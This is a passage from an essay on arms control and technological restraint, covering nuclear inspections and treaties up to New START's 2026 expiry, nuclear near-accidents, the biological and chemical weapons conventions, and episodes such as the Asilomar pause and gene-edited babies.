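For decades inspectors looked mainly at material that governments had declared, so a country could pass every inspection while cheating in an undeclared building. Iraq, a member of the NPT, did this for years. Inspectors who visited its main nuclear research center found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on a bomb elsewhere, including in other buildings at the same center. One of their methods of enriching uranium used huge electromagnets, a Manhattan Project technique that Western experts considered obsolete. Inspectors uncovered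 the full program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let UN teams search the country. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice, but it binds only countries that accept it, about 140 when Robichaud wrote.

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating early, but this did not stop it. In 1992 they analyzed samples from a reprocessing plant and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them examine two waste sites that might have settled the matter. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. This is the clearest case of a country breaking out of the treaty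 to build nuclear weapons. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the country may now have about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan got around the export controls. In the 1970s he took designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from his job in the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program. He later ran a network of workshops and middlemen that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings for a bomb. In 2003 Western governments seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, which gave up its program that December. Libya had the drawings and thousands of parts, but it lacked the industry to make use of them and had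 not enriched a useful amount of uranium.

South Africa disarmed voluntarily. It built six bombs while outside the NPT, and in 1989 its government decided to dismantle them. The war in nearby Angola was ending, the Soviet threat was fading, and the bombs were an obstacle to better foreign relations. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the bombs in 1993. Inspectors could check its account because the government wanted to be believed and opened its records. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much bomb material the plant could have made, compared this with what the government had declared, and found no sign of a hidden stock.

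Iran has been more difficult. The IAEA has concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s, and the agency cannot tell whether some of the material from that period is still outside its inspections. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025).

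At least six NPT members have done secret nuclear work that broke their commitments: Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. Only North Korea is known to have built a bomb. Inspections alone don't explain why the others did not, because Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and war ended Iraq's later program.

### Limits on the two largest arsenals

Countries that already had nuclear weapons built far more of them than all other countries combined could have. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By January 2026 the total had fallen 83 percent to about 12,187, and the United States and Russia owned about 86 percent of them. Beginning in 1972, the two countries negotiated a series of limits, mainly through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear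 Forces (INF) Treaty, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, the last of which was New START.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years; a companion treaty restricted missile defenses | Satellites and other remote observation | The freeze expired in 1977; the United States left the companion treaty in 2002 |
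| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 long-range launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Remote observation, with rules against hiding data from missile tests | Never ratified, though both sides broadly kept to it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections at bases, and inspectors stationed outside a missile plant in each country | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
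| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on 700 deployed launchers, with 800 launchers in all | Up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges and remote observation | Expired in February 2026 |

At first the negotiators limited weapons that satellites could see. Satellite photographs showed missile silos and submarines under construction, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to admit inspectors under SALT I. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. But the photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries began putting several on each missile, and the arms race continued without breaking the treaty.

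The INF Treaty became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which Stalin had resisted four decades earlier. Because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, finding even one would be evidence of cheating. Its inspections ended in 2001, after both sides had finished destroying their missiles. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the dispute eventually ended the treaty.

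Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. These visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department still saw no large-scale breach. The department judged from remote observation that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

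Analysts disagree about how much these treaties reduced the arsenals. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of agreements between the two countries with the dramatic cuts since the Cold War. Kristensen and colleagues argue that officials give recent agreements too much credit, since most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. Some of the largest cuts involved no treaty. In 1991 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without any inspections. None of the agreements in the table required either country to destroy a nuclear warhead. The end of the Cold War probably made both governments want to cut their arsenals, while the treaties helped each see that the other was cutting too.

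### After New START

When New START expired on February 5, 2026, the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied and that Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister then said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials also wanted to deal with China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first.

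Both countries could quickly deploy more warheads because they have many in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading as many as possible onto existing missiles and bombers could nearly double the deployed arsenals. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but its submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. The federation considers a maximum buildup very unlikely, but expects each side to plan for the worst now that they know less about each other.

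Diplomacy has so far produced little. In September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement. The statement also had no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that it was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

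The number of usable warheads is rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that military stockpiles held 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, though part of the increase comes from a revised estimate for Russia. The overall total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. China now has about 620 warheads, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's.

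This buildup also strains the NPT, whose non-nuclear members gave up the bomb partly in return for a promise of disarmament. The treaty's members normally meet every five years to review it and try to agree on a joint document. On May 22, 2026, their conference ended without one for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The five official nuclear powers had already worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft.

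The conference president called the failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty remains in force, with 191 members by the UN's count, and the UN's disarmament chief stressed that its legal obligations still apply, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### Near-accidents

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. One of the closest calls came in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. It dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One bomb opened its parachute and went through most of the steps that would follow a deliberate release. Parker Jones, a government weapons engineer, concluded in 1969 that one low-voltage switch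 had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have bypassed that switch.

People could also have started a war by mistake. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was dangerously hot and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. According to Orlov, a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, then helped to calm the captain. Other Soviet veterans doubt that the captain gave this order.

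On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used such incidents to test two theories of accidents. Optimists held that organizations can run dangerous technology almost without failure if they put safety first, install backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are eventually unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too quickly for people to intervene. Sagan found many more close calls in the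 records of the American nuclear forces than the optimists' theory implied, even though these forces had seemed an easy case for the optimists because they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful.

Safety measures created some of the danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack on the base. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide or play down mistakes, which made it harder for their organizations to learn from them. He thought good management could make accidents rarer but not rule them out.

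Defenders answer that the safeguards worked. The switch at Goldsboro stayed open. At Thule the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium but, as the designers had intended, caused no nuclear explosion. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he did so correctly. After Thule the United States also stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons on board, and engineers later fitted bombs with safety devices that could better withstand fire and stray electricity. These are achievements, but a system with several independent safeguards should almost never depend on the last one, and at Goldsboro the system apparently did.

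### Institutions or luck

On one reading of this history, institutions partly succeeded. Alliances, inspections and export controls discouraged most countries from building the bomb, treaties helped to shrink the arsenals, and engineers prevented an accidental nuclear explosion. On the other, most countries never wanted the bomb much, the arsenals shrank because the Soviet Union collapsed, and the world survived through luck.

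The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk has been low. Two hostile countries have had the bomb for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 46 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been about 93 percent. A tenfold reduction in the yearly risk therefore only about doubles the chance of avoiding war. The record does count against much higher estimates, since at 3 percent a year that chance would have been only about 10 percent.

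Historians could learn more from near-accidents if they can establish how many safeguards were left each time. Institutions deserve much of the credit if the first or second safeguard stopped nearly every failure, but luck played a larger part if many failures reached the last one. Most of the detailed evidence is American, so Russian, Chinese or Pakistani records could change their conclusions considerably.

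The timing of governments' decisions helps show whether institutions limited the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea dropped its program soon after an ally threatened to leave it unprotected, which supports the case that they did. Documents showing that other governments had lost interest before anyone pressured them would weaken that case.

The end of New START is another test of what limited the arsenals. If the treaty did, both countries should now start deploying many more long-range warheads. If cost or a lack of military need did, numbers may stay close to the old limits. But outsiders will find it harder to tell, because, as Kristensen and Korda note, the treaty's official figures ended with it.

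## Bans on biological and chemical weapons, with and without inspection

Most of the nuclear treaties gave their members some way of checking on one another. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave them none, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created one of the most intrusive inspection systems governments have ever accepted. The two treaties are otherwise similar, since each bans a whole class of weapon and, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, makes no exception for the great powers. Comparing them is the closest we have to a historical experiment on what verification adds, although inspection was not the only difference.

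### A gentleman's agreement

Diplomats had long treated germs and poison gas as one subject. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited countries from using either in war but let them keep stocks. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the biological weapons treaty, Britain proposed in 1969 to ban biological weapons separately. The United States agreed. It argued that many countries kept chemical weapons to deter attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same, whereas biological weapons posed fewer difficulties. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty until March 1971, and the two superpowers agreed on a text within months after that.

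Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or any weapon for delivering them. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms or set permitted amounts. Doctors need dangerous germs to make and test vaccines, so whether work is lawful depends on its purpose. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

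American officials thought the Soviet Union unlikely to accept inspectors on its soil. The chief American negotiator called the resulting treaty a "gentleman's agreement", according to Cross (2021). The United States could accept such an agreement because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the decision Joy later took as his model. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

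### The program behind the treaty

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974, after signing the treaty but before it took effect, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organization that hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people across 52 sites at its height, and that military laboratories employed about 15,000 more. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. According to Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, most of the institutes that broke the treaty date from after 1972, so the Soviet program was growing while the American one was closing down.

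Part of the reason was scientific politics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that he had won over the leadership.

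Moscow also distrusted Nixon. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still secretly working on weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false but may not have passed the truth on. His account of motives rests mainly on interviews with civilian scientists, because the government's documents are still secret.

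If he is right, the Soviet Union was competing with an American program that had already ended. The United States had no inspection system through which to prove that it had stopped, and a suspicious general could dismiss a guided tour. Inspection might not have persuaded officials who wanted a Soviet program anyway, but it would have made it harder for them to claim that the American one continued. The treaty also made Western governments less watchful. Davis recalls that they cut budgets and closed the intelligence desks that had followed biological weapons.

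### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Ural Mountains, began to die of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects grazing animals. The following year American officials blamed an accident at a military laboratory in the city, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States. They described 96 cases and attributed all 64 deaths to intestinal anthrax. Several American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

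Meselson's team got into Sverdlovsk in 1992. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) explained that they reconstructed the outbreak from a list of the dead that the government had used to compensate families, the names on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives about where each victim had been that week. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 survivors.

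They then mapped where the victims had been. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Five of these were reservists who lived and worked outside the strip, and their classes began on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip that day and seldom blew in that direction for the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometers away. Contaminated meat would not have caused illness along the path of the wind, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

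Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and was now Russia's president, had already told a newspaper in May 1992 that the KGB had privately conceded that "our military development was the cause". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992), he also said that the military had moved the laboratories to another region and carried on. But the chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee soon expressed doubt that the infection came from the military site, and the question stayed open until the map settled it.

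The accident exposed hidden cheating, but outsiders took 13 years to establish what had happened, and a single outbreak could not show them the size of the program, which they learned from defectors. In 1986 a Soviet ambassador assured the treaty's members that his country had no biological weapons and did no work on them. Three years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. When George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev, he denied that any program existed. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported that Russian officials finally admitted in 1992 that banned work had continued until March of that year.

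In September 1992 the U.S., U.K. and Russian governments announced that Russia had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programs. They also agreed to visits to one another's laboratories. Western experts saw the nominally civilian sites, but when Leitenberg wrote in May 1996, Russia had still not opened its military ones. Zilinskas found them still closed to outsiders twenty years later. He adds that under Vladimir Putin senior officials again claimed that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

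Countries other than the Soviet Union also pursued biological weapons. Leitenberg writes that by the end of the 1980s at least half a dozen countries had decided to develop them, so the treaty had not stopped the weapons from spreading either.

### Why the inspection talks collapsed

The treaty's members later tried to add a way to verify compliance. In 1991 they asked government experts to study possible methods, and in 1994 they set up a group to draft a binding agreement. By 2001 the group's chairman had a complete draft. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted some routine visits, and a new international body would have investigated suspected violations.

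Rosenberg points out in *Allergic Reaction* that American presidents of both parties had wanted a stronger treaty. But in July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft and withdrew from the negotiations. The US representative said the visits would not catch cheats and would put biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Even the Clinton administration, which supported the talks, had conceded that it did not think the treaty "verifiable" in the American sense, according to the Cato Institute. Cato itself objected that inspectors would have to enter private companies, which raises privacy and property questions that counting government missiles does not.

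Supporters of the draft thought that declarations and visits together would force a cheat to keep a false story consistent for years in front of experts, though they did not claim that visits would catch every violation. Two months after the rejection, The New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefense projects without declaring them to other members. The US government called the projects lawful, and some arms control experts disagreed. Both had seen the same facts, so even full disclosure would not have ended the argument.

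Members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group has to agree on recommendations in seven areas, including compliance, in time for a review conference in 2027. It had five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed about export controls. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the group in December that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. Dando and Whitby (2025), who worked on the issue as outside experts during the 1990s talks, think rapid progress is unlikely.

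### Counting chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took two decades longer to negotiate than the Biological Weapons Convention. By the time diplomats finished it, Gorbachev had accepted inspectors under the missile treaty of 1987, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. In June 1992 Bush and Yeltsin called for negotiators to finish that summer (*Joint Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992). The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

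Within 30 days of joining the treaty, a country must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and submit a plan for destroying both. It must also report each year on civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them, so a factory using a common industrial material faces fewer checks than a laboratory working with a recognized weapon.

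Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compare the declarations with what they find. They counted and sealed the weapons in storage and watched, in person and by camera, as the owners destroyed them. In a typical year they also visit more than 200 industrial sites, usually at a few days' notice.

Routine inspections cover only what a government has declared, a weakness that Iraq also exploited in nuclear inspections. To address this, the treaty allows challenge inspections, in which any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect unrelated secrets,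 but it must let the inspectors onto the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for such an inspection. The United States publicly accused several countries of cheating in that period, but a government that demands an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and the accused country benefits if the inspectors find nothing. The power to demand an inspection may still deter cheats who expect someone to use it, but that expectation weakens with each year that no one does.

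The destruction of declared weapons was much more successful. Eight countries declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Russia and the United States missed the 2012 deadline, largely because destroying the agents safely was slow and expensive. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpile in Kentucky on July 7, 2023. The destruction of a nuclear arsenal on that scale has never been verified under a treaty.

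### Syria and the poisonings

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal under which the government gave up its chemical weapons instead. It declared about 1,300 metric tons, which other countries removed and destroyed during the country's civil war.

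But Syria had not declared everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that the Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017, and the OPCW later blamed it for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in the town of Douma in 2018. Russia had vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation in November 2017, so the OPCW's members voted to let its own staff identify attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was about the most they could do without the Security Council. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors back. The OPCW suspected that Syria had more than 100 sites connected to chemical weapons, far more than Assad had admitted.

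In March 2018, less than six months after Russia said it had finished destroying its chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. Skripal survived, but the poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and members added Novichok agents to the treaty's lists the following year. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

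Inspectors could verify the destruction of thousands of tons, but they had little chance of finding the small quantity needed for an assassination. In both countries they were better at establishing what had happened in an attack than at preventing one. A powerful ally or a permanent seat on the Security Council protected the accused from the heaviest penalties.

### Did inspection make the difference?

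The world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles were destroyed under a treaty with inspectors, while a biological weapons program with some 65,000 employees stayed hidden under a treaty without them. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because governments may have cared less about chemical weapons. Andrian Danilevich, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff, told interviewers that nuclear weapons had made chemical ones "a secondary means of armed conflict", which his country kept only for retaliation. In May 1991, before the chemical weapons treaty existed, Bush promised to give up even chemical retaliation once the treaty took effect, provided the Soviet Union joined.

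Low military value helps to explain why the superpowers could agree to disarm, but not why one treaty fared so much better than the other. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads had about as little need for biological weapons as for chemical ones, and the Soviet Union built a huge biological program anyway. Weaker countries valued chemical weapons more. Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s, and Assad used them against his own people even after promising not to. The United States argued in 1969 that countries would keep their chemical weapons unless they could be sure their rivals had none, which also suggests that countries would not have agreed to a ban without inspection.

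The end of the Cold War also explains some of the chemical treaty's success. In 1972 the Soviet government would probably have refused a biological treaty with inspectors, so the realistic choice was between an unverified ban and no ban. Soviet secrecy kept inspectors out and made cheating easy, and much of that secrecy had gone by 1993, when the chemical treaty was signed.

The most serious objection is that biological inspectors would have had a harder job. A chemical arsenal takes up warehouses, but a biological program can keep small samples and grow more when it needs them, using equipment that also makes vaccines, a difficulty Joy foresaw in commercial fields generally. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider powers than any ordinary treaty gives, but Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. MIT Technology Review reported that Iraq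 later moved equipment and tampered with cameras at supposedly civilian plants while inspections were suspended. The inspectors could not confirm that the program had ended and continued to suspect a hidden stock. After the American-led invasion of 2003, search teams found none and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s.

Even so, the Soviet program was so large that inspectors would not have had to be very perceptive to notice it. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat's sites in 1993 and 1994, they found what American officials called a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". Defectors had already revealed where to look, and inspectors in 1980 would not have had that information. But a government that expected such visits would have had to run a smaller program or spend much more on disguising its factories as commercial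 ones.

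## Technologies that were held back, from gene engineering to CFCs

Governments negotiated the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons after the weapons already existed. Vinge claimed more broadly that any technology with large economic or military advantages will arrive even if the law forbids it. Evidence against this claim has to come from technologies that people wanted and could have built or kept using, but did not. Most of that evidence comes from civilian science and industry.

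### The pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can make human cells in a laboratory dish cancerous. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged Berg to drop it, and he did in early 1972, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). Many people entering the field had trained as biochemists and knew little about keeping germs inside a laboratory.

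The work soon became much easier because researchers found an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so that pieces from different species join up on their own. By 1973 they could splice frog genes into bacteria, which copied the genes as they multiplied. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about this spliced DNA, which they called recombinant DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that used DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The physicists of 1939 and 1940, by contrast, had kept quiet about their results but continued their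 experiments.

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants wanted most experiments to go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. There would be four levels of protection, ranging from wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs. They planned to start with strict standards and adjust them as they learned more.

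In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, one participant recalled that most people at the conference were mainly excited about doing the work.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research in America, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. Institutions that took its money had to follow them, and a committee at each university checked that researchers did. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them quickly and scientists would accept them more readily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not police the research it pays for. But in 1981 the NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a Californian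 doctor who had given recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without the necessary approval.

Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, and no national law bound them to the NIH guidelines. Talbot recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Some cities made their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for six months while a board of seven residents with no prior knowledge of recombinant DNA studied the matter. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

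NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. In 1977 experts agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered most of the required precautions in December 1978 and revised the guidelines about every three months after that. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), about 80 percent of studies used K-12, and in July 1981 the NIH committee voted to exempt work with it. When Talbot wrote in 1983, scientists had been doing such experiments for more than ten years without demonstrating any actual hazard.

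This was a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists accepted limits before they understood the risk and loosened them afterwards. It is weaker evidence that people can hold a technology back. The pause lasted about seven months, researchers gave up very little, and the danger turned out to be small. It also did not stop people who worked in secret. The Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat in the same period, and Soviet weapons scientists later engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, which Berg's letter had asked everyone to put off.

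### Edited babies

Changes to an embryo's DNA pass to that person's descendants, and for decades most geneticists thought nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban became harder to keep after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen spot. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had altered a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the girls resistant to the virus. Other scientists condemned the experiment as reckless, partly because doctors already had safer ways to protect the babies from their father's infection.

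In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practicing medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited baby had been born. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

No other country rushed to take advantage of He's work. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement to abstain and it might make them more competitive.

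Companies have begun to test this restraint. Preventive, a San Francisco firm whose backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to find out whether doctors could edit embryos safely. It is doing laboratory research and has not announced any pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics, founded the same year, also wants to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Three organizations for gene and cell therapy responded by calling for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing (Flinn, 2025, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). Their members develop treatments for existing patients, and another scandal could damage that business.

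China punished He Jiankui, the one scientist known to have broken the taboo on creating gene-edited babies, but only after the babies were born. Stopping his work caused no great commercial loss. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one, so few of them need gene editing. Demand could be much greater if editing became safe and could give healthy children advantages such as a lower risk of heart disease.

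### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA contains right-handed sugars, but chemists can make the mirror image of either. A bacterium made entirely of mirror-image molecules might infect people, animals and plants without their immune systems detecting it, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on their article, describes the threat as distant and avoidable if people know about it.

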